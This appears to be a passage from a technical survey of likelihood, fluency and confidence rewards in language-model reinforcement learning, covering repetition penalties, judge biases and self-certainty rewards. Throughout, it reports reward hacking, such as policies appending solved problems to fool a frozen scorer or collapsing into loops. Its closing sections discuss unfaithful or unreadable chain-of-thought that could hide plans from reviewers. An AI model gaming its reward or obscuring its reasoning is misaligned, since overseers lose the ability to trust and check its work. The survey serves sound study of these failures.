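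With this method, the repetition score fell to 7.52, and the policy kept 93% of its initial entropy, compared with 73% for the baseline. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons, but they did not compare its stories with the baseline's. Motwani and colleagues report repetition only for the complete method, so it isn't clear whether the pairwise comparisons or the changing criteria reduced it. Adding a KL penalty lowered the automatic win rate against the original model from 73.9% to 50.5%, erasing nearly all of the gain.

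The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had judges from two families of seven-billion-parameter models choose between a short story and the same words in random order. A judge passed if it chose the intact story at least 80% of the time. Every judge passed when asked which response was better. When asked which was more creative, only the two base models passed, and one of the models with further training chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

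A creativity reward from that judge would reinforce word salad. The judges were small and fairly old models, so the failure may not carry over to current ones. But the test needs only a few hundred comparisons, and a developer can run it with the exact prompt that will supply the reward. A fluency judge should also rank a story above a looped version of it, but this test did not include that comparison.

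### Penalties for repetition

The simplest substitute counts repeated sequences of n words, known as n-grams. Repetition is 1 minus the ratio of distinct to total n-grams, the same ratio that Li and colleagues used in their fluency reward:

reward = task reward − λ × max(0, repetition − τ)

Here λ is the weight of the penalty and τ is an allowance for ordinary repetition. The calculation needs no model and responds directly to loops. It also has two predictable kinds of error, as these invented examples show:

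| Text | Repetition, n = 2 | Repetition, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| "The film was dull." three times | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| "The film was dull. The movie was boring. The picture was tedious." | 0 | 0 |
| "The reference model is frozen. The policy starts as the reference model. Only the policy changes." | 0.20 | 0 |

The second text makes the same point three times but repeats no pair of words, so the penalty is zero for any n above 1. A policy that produces little content can therefore avoid the penalty by paraphrasing itself. The third text repeats technical terms because they are the right terms, and with n = 2 it is penalized more than the paraphrases. Counting longer sequences removes the penalty on the third text but still leaves the paraphrases unpenalized.

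A constant allowance also favors short answers, which have less room for repetition. YoloMT avoided most of this problem by setting its allowances from good captions of about the required length.

If the policy also receives a likelihood reward, the penalty has to exceed the reward added by looping. Suppose the fluency reward has weight w and looping raises the mean log-likelihood from −2 to −0.2. Looping then adds 1.8w to the reward, and the penalty subtracts at most λ × (1 − τ). With an allowance τ of 0.1, λ has to be more than 2w for looping to lower the total reward. Raising λ doesn't prevent paraphrased repetition, which the penalty doesn't detect. Paraphrased repetition may even receive a higher likelihood reward if a restatement is easier to predict than a new thought.

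Training against repetition is older than the current reward recipes. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues published in 2020, adds a loss to ordinary next-token training. For a token c that the model should avoid, such as one that has already appeared, the loss is −log(1 − p(c)). This loss rises from 0.11 when the model gives c a probability of 0.1 to 2.30 when the probability is 0.9. By 2021, researchers had also used reinforcement learning to reduce repetition directly. Combining it with unlikelihood training reduced repetition further without making the language model worse.

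The two techniques complement each other. The unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of a repeated token whether or not the model would have chosen it. A reward applies only to texts that the policy has sampled, but it can depend on the whole text.

### Training on the policy's own text

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on text it has just written, which is called on-policy training. Ordinary fine-tuning instead raises the probability of text from other sources, including any mistakes in that text. A model that starts out fluent rarely writes broken sentences, so on-policy training might keep it fluent without a fluency reward.

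In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Bokmål, a written standard of Norwegian, which has about five million speakers. They knew of no human-written set of instructions and answers in Norwegian, and the usual substitute is machine translation from English. Translated text often sounds slightly foreign, and a model trained on it learns to write the same way.

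They started from a model with 11 billion parameters that had already read a large amount of Norwegian, and continued in two stages:

1. The model learned the form of a conversation from 1,000 English examples, in a single pass.
2. It answered Norwegian prompts eight times each. A judge model graded the answers with the help of an English reference answer, and reinforcement learning favored the better ones.

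The judge was Mistral Nemo, whose Norwegian is poor. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same starting model on machine-translated answers to the same prompts. Five native speakers then compared the fluency of the two answers in each of 300 pairs, which took each speaker 15 to 20 hours.

| | Wins against translated fine-tuning | Wins against Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy training | 67.5% | 91.8% |
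| Translated fine-tuning | – | 87.5% |

A tie counts as half a win. The annotators rated about a third of the pairs from the two Norwegian-trained models as equally fluent, so the difference between these models came mostly from occasional foreign-sounding phrases.

The judge's own fluency hardly affected the fluency of the trained policy. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges, whose own Norwegian scored between 39.0 and 84.2 on an automatic fluency scale from 0 to 100. The resulting policies scored between 92.1 and 94.2, and the correlation between judge and policy scores was only 0.067. A judge apparently does not need to write the language well, as long as it understands it well enough to grade the content.

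The automatic scale could itself serve as a fluency reward. Its scorer learned from pairs of texts in which one version was more natural than the other. Some pairs came from student essays before and after correction. Others consisted of a Norwegian sentence and the result of translating it into English and back. For each pair, training minimized

loss = −log sigmoid(score of the natural text − score of the unnatural text)

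The scorer thus learned to tell specific kinds of bad Norwegian from good Norwegian, while a likelihood reward only measures what is common. It agreed with the annotators' majority in 85.5% of the pairs that had a winner. Two thirds of the pairs included an answer from Mistral Nemo, which lost about nine times out of ten, so high agreement was easier to reach. Nobody in this study trained a policy against the scorer, and a loop of correct sentences resembles neither kind of bad example it learned from.

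The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy training. The objective included a KL penalty, which may also have preserved fluency. The comparison model also differed in its data, since it learned from translations. When Samuel and colleagues translated the 1,000 first-stage examples into Norwegian, the final policy's fluency fell from 94.2 to 91.0. This suggests that translated text caused much of the loss in fluency. Fine-tuning on answers written by Norwegians might have preserved fluency just as well.

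On-policy training also does not protect a policy whose reward favors disfluent text. Llama 2 collapsed into loops while training on its own samples, and the rubric baseline that inserted foreign tokens into English stories was also on-policy. The judge of the Norwegian answers graded content, so broken Norwegian probably earned no extra reward. A likelihood reward would have had little disfluency to correct there and could have introduced some.

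### Likelihood hidden in learned rewards

Many task rewards come from people's preferences or from model judges. If either group favors predictable text, the task reward already contains a likelihood reward. Suppose a learned reward consists of true quality plus α times the log-likelihood under the reference model. A developer who adds an explicit fluency reward of weight a and a KL penalty of weight b then gets the best policy

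q(y) = p(y)^(1 + (a + α)/b) × exp(quality(y)/b) / Z

This is the earlier formula for sharpening with a + α in place of a, so the preference for likely text counts twice. For the three equally good answers to which the reference model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best policies are:

| Explicit weight a | Hidden weight α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
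| 0 | b | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| b | b | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Some evidence suggests that α is above zero for human raters. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the group that described the likelihood trap) found that annotators favor responses to which base models assign higher likelihood, even among responses matched for correctness. They call this tendency typicality bias. Because the bias is in the preferences themselves, a reward model that reproduced them perfectly would preserve it, and collecting more ratings would not remove it.

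Model judges may have a similar bias. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) studied why judges favor their own writing and, according to Nik Khah and Bahreini, found that judges give low-perplexity text higher scores than human raters do, whoever wrote it. A judge's apparent preference for its own writing would then be a preference for text it can easily predict.

Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the size of such a bias. Each of their judges compared 200 pairs of short stories, and a regression estimated how the probability of choosing a story changed with its mean log-likelihood, holding length constant. The question was which story was better. Reward models usually convert a reward difference d into a choice probability of sigmoid(d), which has a slope of 1/4 when the choice is even. Multiplying the estimates by four therefore gives a rough hidden weight on the mean log-likelihood:

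| Judge | Change in choice probability per unit of mean log-likelihood | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | +5.7 points | 0.23 |
| OLMo-2, fully trained | +6.9 points | 0.28 |
| Zephyr, base model | −2.4 points | −0.10 |
| Zephyr, fully trained | −7.6 points | −0.30 |

The estimates for the two families have opposite signs, and only the one for the OLMo-2 base model is clearly different from zero. The stories in an average pair differed by about 0.3 to 0.45 units, so even the OLMo-2 base model's preference shifted its choices by only two or three percentage points. Further training did not detectably strengthen the preference, but ten story prompts are too few to rule out an increase of up to about five points on the most unequal pairs. Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of the two stories.

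These estimates have two weaknesses. The stories in each pair came from different training stages, so the more predictable one may also have differed in quality. The estimates also cover only ordinary stories, so they don't imply that the same linear trend in a judge's preference would extend to text that loops.

In the same study, fine-tuning on example answers made models' stories more predictable to an unrelated model, and later training on preferences did not add to the effect. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after fine-tuning and 24.0% less surprising after preference training. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. This complicates the idea that annotators' taste makes trained models predictable. However, the stories did become less surprising to each family's own trained model after preference training, so preferences may have strengthened habits specific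 to the family.

The size of the double count is therefore uncertain and probably depends on the judge. A developer can estimate it by scoring answers of similar quality with the learned reward and checking whether the likelier ones score higher. If they do, capping the explicit fluency reward or setting its weight to zero won't solve the problem, because the learned reward still favors likely text, without a cap. The developer would have to subtract the estimated effect from the learned reward or add a target that penalizes excess likelihood. A task reward that only checks whether a program runs or a calculation is correct doesn't score wording, so any preference for likely text has to come from elsewhere in training.

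## Likelihood rewards on a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and the reward in training usually depends only on the final answer that follows it. Three further rewards can be computed from token probabilities. They differ in which text they score and in which model supplies the probabilities:

| Reward | Scored text | Source of the probabilities | Intended to measure |
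|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | The reasoning | A frozen scoring model | Whether the reasoning reads like ordinary language |
| Confidence | The reasoning and the answer | The policy itself | How certain the policy is |
| Answer likelihood | A known correct answer, placed after the reasoning | Usually the policy | Whether the reasoning leads to the right answer |

Only the readability reward is a fluency reward. Most of the published experiments concern the other two.

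### Confidence under the policy itself

With a frozen scoring model p, a policy q earns Σ q(y) log p(y) on average. When the policy scores its own text, q replaces p and the average becomes the negative of the policy's entropy. For the three answers to which the frozen model gave 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two versions compare as follows:

| Policy | Reward from the frozen model | Reward from the policy itself |
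|---|---|---|
| Copies the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Always writes A | −0.69 | 0 |
| Always writes C | −1.61 | 0 |

The frozen model is a fixed standard that scores A above C. A policy that scores itself gets the maximum reward for always writing the same text, whether that text is correct, wrong or gibberish. Because of the same sharpening effect, the result of training then depends on which text was already likely under the policy.

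Such a reward is appealing because it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Language models are often less certain on unfamiliar problems, so certainty may be a rough sign of correctness. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, tested a reward called self-certainty. It is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the policy's next-token distribution, averaged over all positions. With a three-word vocabulary, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at a position give a self-certainty of 0.51, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.98. Unlike log-likelihood, self-certainty at a given position doesn't depend on which token the policy draws there.

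They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. GRPO used either self-certainty or the correctness of the answer as the reward:

| Reward | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Writing programs | Predicting program output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correctness | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
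| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty came close to the correctness reward in mathematics and did better on programming, which neither run had trained on. But the self-certainty run's mathematics scores peaked early. After ten steps they were 81.1% and 61.8%, slightly above its main results. The correctness run's scores were 75.8% and 59.6% at that point and kept improving.

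In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded low token entropy instead. To test whether the policy was only learning the required answer format, they also trained models on a reward for format alone. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on 30 problems from a high-school mathematics contest was 11.0% before training, 15.6% with the format reward and 27.0% with the entropy reward. However, the models trained on the test questions, although without the answers. On school mathematics, the one benchmark with separate training questions, the entropy reward beat the format reward for only three of six models. Most models already scored above 85% there, so they had little room to improve.

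The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes three ways that Agarwal and colleagues (2025) lowered entropy. One used a reinforcement learning reward, another fine-tuned the model directly on its own outputs, and the third adjusted token probabilities during generation without changing the model's parameters. They assumed that a model can already reason better than its ordinary samples suggest, and that concentrating probability on its most confident outputs brings out this ability.

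### Why the gains reverse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several models for longer with self-certainty, low token entropy and mean log-likelihood under the policy. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, in some cases to below its starting level. They sorted the answers of Qwen2.5-3B to 500 competition problems by correctness and format:

| Step | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | Wrong answer |
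|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 |

The early gain came entirely from formatting. The number of correct answers, regardless of format, fell from 291 to 289 and then to 261. The paper gives the last figure as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261, so the totals for right and wrong answers seem to be swapped. The decline is about half as large as reported.

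Zhang and colleagues also found that models with low initial entropy, such as those already trained to follow instructions, gained little, but Prabhudesai and colleagues saw gains when they trained only models of that kind. The number of training problems may explain part of the difference, since the contest sets that Prabhudesai and colleagues used had 30 and 83 problems. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), earlier experiments stayed stable with up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. The paper attributes this collapse to coupling between problems, meaning that an update for one problem changes how the model answers others. Removing the direction that the updates shared eliminated the collapse, and restoring that direction brought it back. The researchers also found that models that were confident from the start never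 collapsed.

The broadest comparison is *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Four measure the policy's confidence. The fifth, majority voting, rewards answers that match the most common answer among the policy's samples.

| Reward | Main failure |
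|---|---|
| Probability of the whole text | Very short answers |
| Mean log-likelihood | Repetition |
| Low mean token entropy | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Majority voting | Slow loss of accuracy |

The results in the first two rows match the length incentives of sums and means, this time in a model trained for reasoning. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. These settings affected when the decline came, but nearly every run had one. Even with the most stable settings they found, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps.

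They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with mean log-likelihood as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In another test, training on problems that the model mostly got wrong still changed its answers to two other problems from wrong to right. These were favorable cases because the model's most confident samples on them were already usually correct. Confidence rewards can therefore help on problems where confidence and correctness agree, but they provide no way to identify those problems.

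### A frozen scorer is not enough

A frozen scorer provides a fixed standard, but the policy can learn to exploit it. Zhao and colleagues compared a run in which the evolving policy computed self-certainty with one in which a frozen copy of the original model did. With the frozen copy, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. The frozen model could easily predict the added text with confidence, so the addition raised the average self-certainty. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The run with the evolving scorer remained stable.

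This result doesn't restore the missing standard. A frozen scorer keeps the same weaknesses throughout training, so a trick that works once keeps working. An evolving scorer may stop rewarding that trick, but it still rewards the policy for becoming certain of whatever it writes. The declines that Zhang and colleagues and He and colleagues observed all happened with evolving scorers. Both kinds of scorer have failure modes, but a frozen one at least allows a cap or target, because a given level of likelihood continues to mean the same thing.

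### Confidence tied to correctness

When correct answers are available, confidence can change the size of the reward without deciding its sign. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) adds the following term to the usual reward for a correct answer:

- α × exp(−H) if the answer is correct
- −β × exp(−H) if the answer is wrong

Here H measures the policy's entropy, and α and β are positive weights. The reward now penalizes a policy that becomes certain of a wrong answer. If both weights are 1, a confident response with H = 0.1 gains 0.90 when right and loses 0.90 when wrong, while a hesitant one with H = 2 gains or loses only 0.14.

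Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, applied a similar idea to training a judge that compares two answers. They had only a few thousand human preferences and wanted to get more out of each one:

1. The model compares two answers several times and writes down its reasoning each time, without being told which answer people preferred.
2. A program computes the perplexity of each piece of reasoning and converts it to a score, exp(−perplexity / τ), where τ is a scaling constant.
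3. A correct verdict counts as a strong accept (level 2) if the score is above a threshold and as a weak accept (level 1) otherwise. A wrong verdict counts as a strong reject (level −2) above the threshold and as a weak reject (level −1) below it.
4. Preference training pairs every correct judgment with every wrong one and weights each pair by log(1 + exp(α × difference in level)).

With α = 1, a pair of strong judgments has a weight of 4.02 and a pair of weak ones 2.13, so training most heavily penalizes reasoning that is predictable and wrong. Perplexity determines only the strength of a judgment, and the human label determines its direction, so the model can't gain by writing predictable reasoning for the wrong verdict.

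GFRIEND treats low perplexity as a sign of both confidence and coherent writing. A hesitant but careful comparison can have a higher perplexity than a glib one, and would then count for less. GFRIEND's judge started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3,000 preference examples and, according to the paper, performed about as well as judges trained on much larger datasets. That result is for the whole method, including the additional samples, so it doesn't show whether the perplexity levels help on their own.

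### The likelihood of a known answer

An answer-likelihood reward uses the correct answer more directly. *GeneralThinker* (2026) removes the answer that the policy gave, inserts the correct one after the same reasoning, and computes

reward = log probability of the correct answer, given the question and the reasoning

Suppose the correct answer is 12. If the policy gives "12" a probability of 0.6 after one piece of reasoning and 0.1 after another, the log-likelihood rewards are −0.51 and −2.30. Checking a single sampled answer from each could easily give both the same score, for example when both answers are wrong, but the likelihood reward still distinguishes the two pieces of reasoning.

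Several variants use the same probabilities differently:

- VeriFree uses the probability without the logarithm. When a question has only one acceptable answer, this equals the average reward from checking many sampled answers.
- RLPR averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it, the method then subtracts the score that the answer gets without the reasoning.
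- NOVER computes the perplexity of the correct answer and rewards each piece of reasoning according to its rank within the group.

Since the scored answer is fixed, the policy can't exploit the reward by shortening or repeating it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, on competition mathematics:

| Reward | Accuracy, likeliest tokens | Accuracy, random sampling | Perplexity of correct answers |
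|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Correct or not | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability of the answer | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

The rewards produced nearly the same accuracy when the model always chose the most likely token. The log-probability reward produced much lower perplexity because the logarithm heavily penalizes assigning the correct answer a probability near zero. A model trained with this reward keeps some probability on several plausible answers, which also explains why it does worse under random sampling.

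The results were different for mathematical proofs, which have long answers and no simple check. With the log-probability reward, the reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting, so the policy had in effect stopped reasoning. The perplexity of the correct proofs fell from 3.62 to 3.04, the same value that ordinary fine-tuning reached without any reasoning.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely cause of the shortened reasoning. In the original model, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability of the correct answer, so training could raise the reward immediately by cutting the reasoning short. The length later recovered on problems with short answers, but not on proofs. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for brevity preserved the reasoning but made the results worse. They have no complete explanation, but one of their suggestions is that a long answer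 leaves the model room to work things out internally while writing it. They also point to another group that trained for about ten times as long with a related reward and eventually beat ordinary fine-tuning.

These rewards also depend on wording, so a reasoning chain that leads to a correct paraphrase gets less credit than one that leads to the exact reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checking, reports that adding equivalent answers to VeriFree helped only slightly. Even so, a likelihood reward can be more accurate than rule-based or model-based checkers. On general questions, RLPR's score separated answers that people had marked right and wrong with an accuracy measure of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule-based checker reached 0.61 and a model-based one 0.69.

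### What a readability reward would suppress

A model rewarded only for correct answers can produce reasoning that people can't read, just as the early translation models could have developed a private code. Rewarding the reasoning for its likelihood under a frozen language model would discourage unreadable reasoning, but it would also discourage some useful steps.

A readability reward would mainly penalize the few high-entropy tokens at which reasoning can change direction. Zhang and colleagues cite Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), who found that words such as "but", "wait" and "since" often have high entropy. For example, "wait" can introduce a correction, but a scoring model will usually assign it a low probability.

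Suppose a policy solves an equation in 50 tokens with a mean log-likelihood of −0.30. In another sample it adds "Wait, could x also be negative?", which is 8 tokens, with a log-probability of −4 for "Wait" and −0.5 for each of the others. The mean falls to −0.39. If only one of four correct samples in a GRPO group includes the check, its advantage is −1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of 0.58. Because the task rewards are tied, lowering the fluency weight doesn't change these advantages. If the check had corrected a wrong answer, the task reward would outweigh the fluency loss at any moderate weight. The harm would therefore come mainly from easy problems, where the policy could unlearn a habit that it needs on hard ones.

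No experiment in this literature isolates that effect, but confidence rewards provide indirect evidence. During training on self-certainty, the frequency of such words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.007 to 0.003 for Qwen2.5-3B. Zhang and colleagues believe that this first stops the model from overanalyzing and later makes it settle on its first idea. Fewer such words need not mean worse reasoning, since a model with extensive mathematical training kept improving under the same kind of reward.

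A low cap would avoid most of the problem. With a cap at −0.5, both samples in the example earn the full reward, and only text that is much less likely under the scoring model loses any. The scoring model would also have to predict mathematical notation and code well enough not to score them like gibberish.

DeepSeek used a narrower reward for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in 2025. The model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so the developers rewarded the share of words that belonged to the target language. If the target is English and 95 of 100 words are English, the reward is 0.95. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Because the reward counts words and doesn't use likelihood, "wait" counts as much as any other English word, and English words in a meaningless order still get full reward.

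### Whether to grade the reasoning at all

The case for rewarding readability is that people can only check reasoning they can follow. If training gradually replaces ordinary language with fragments or private shorthand, a reviewer can't notice a mistaken assumption or a harmful plan. Preventing that may be worth a small loss in performance.

The opposing view is that developers should not grade the reasoning, and OpenAI has adopted this practice for its own models. Reasoning is useful evidence of how the policy reached its answer because the policy isn't rewarded for making it look good. Once a grader scores the reasoning, the policy can learn to write what the grader favors, which makes the reasoning less informative.

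The disagreement is about whether a reward can change the wording of the reasoning without changing what it reveals. A reward that counts words in the target language probably comes close, but one based on a judge's approval of the content does not. A likelihood reward falls between the two. It doesn't explicitly judge content, but it scores expected statements above unexpected ones, so it could discourage the model from stating an unusual plan, which a reviewer would want to see. A low cap on the reward would also reduce this pressure.

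Researchers don't agree on what makes reasoning readable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compares earlier definitions. One is that a person can read and follow the text, and another is that a weaker model can use it to reject bad answers. According to the paper, reasoning can also be coherent from sentence to sentence and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in. Likelihood is poorly suited to finding such a gap because the sentences around it may all be well written.

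Readable reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that it misreports how the model reached its answer. *TRACE* (2026) summarizes three findings from earlier work. Models' explanations can leave out the factors that drove the answer. Answers can stay the same even after researchers cut off or corrupt the reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually don't mention a hint they used.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often a model's answer depended on the individual steps before it. The rate was below 18% for general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason by reinforcement learning, it was between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks and 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. The models differ in more than their training, and a low rate may partly mean that the questions were easy enough to answer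 without the steps. But a readability reward would give a step the same score whether or not the answer depended on it. RLPR comes closer to testing for this dependence because it compares the correct answer's likelihood with and without the reasoning, so reasoning that has no effect on that likelihood gets no reward. However, reasoning can raise the likelihood without describing how the model arrived at its answer.
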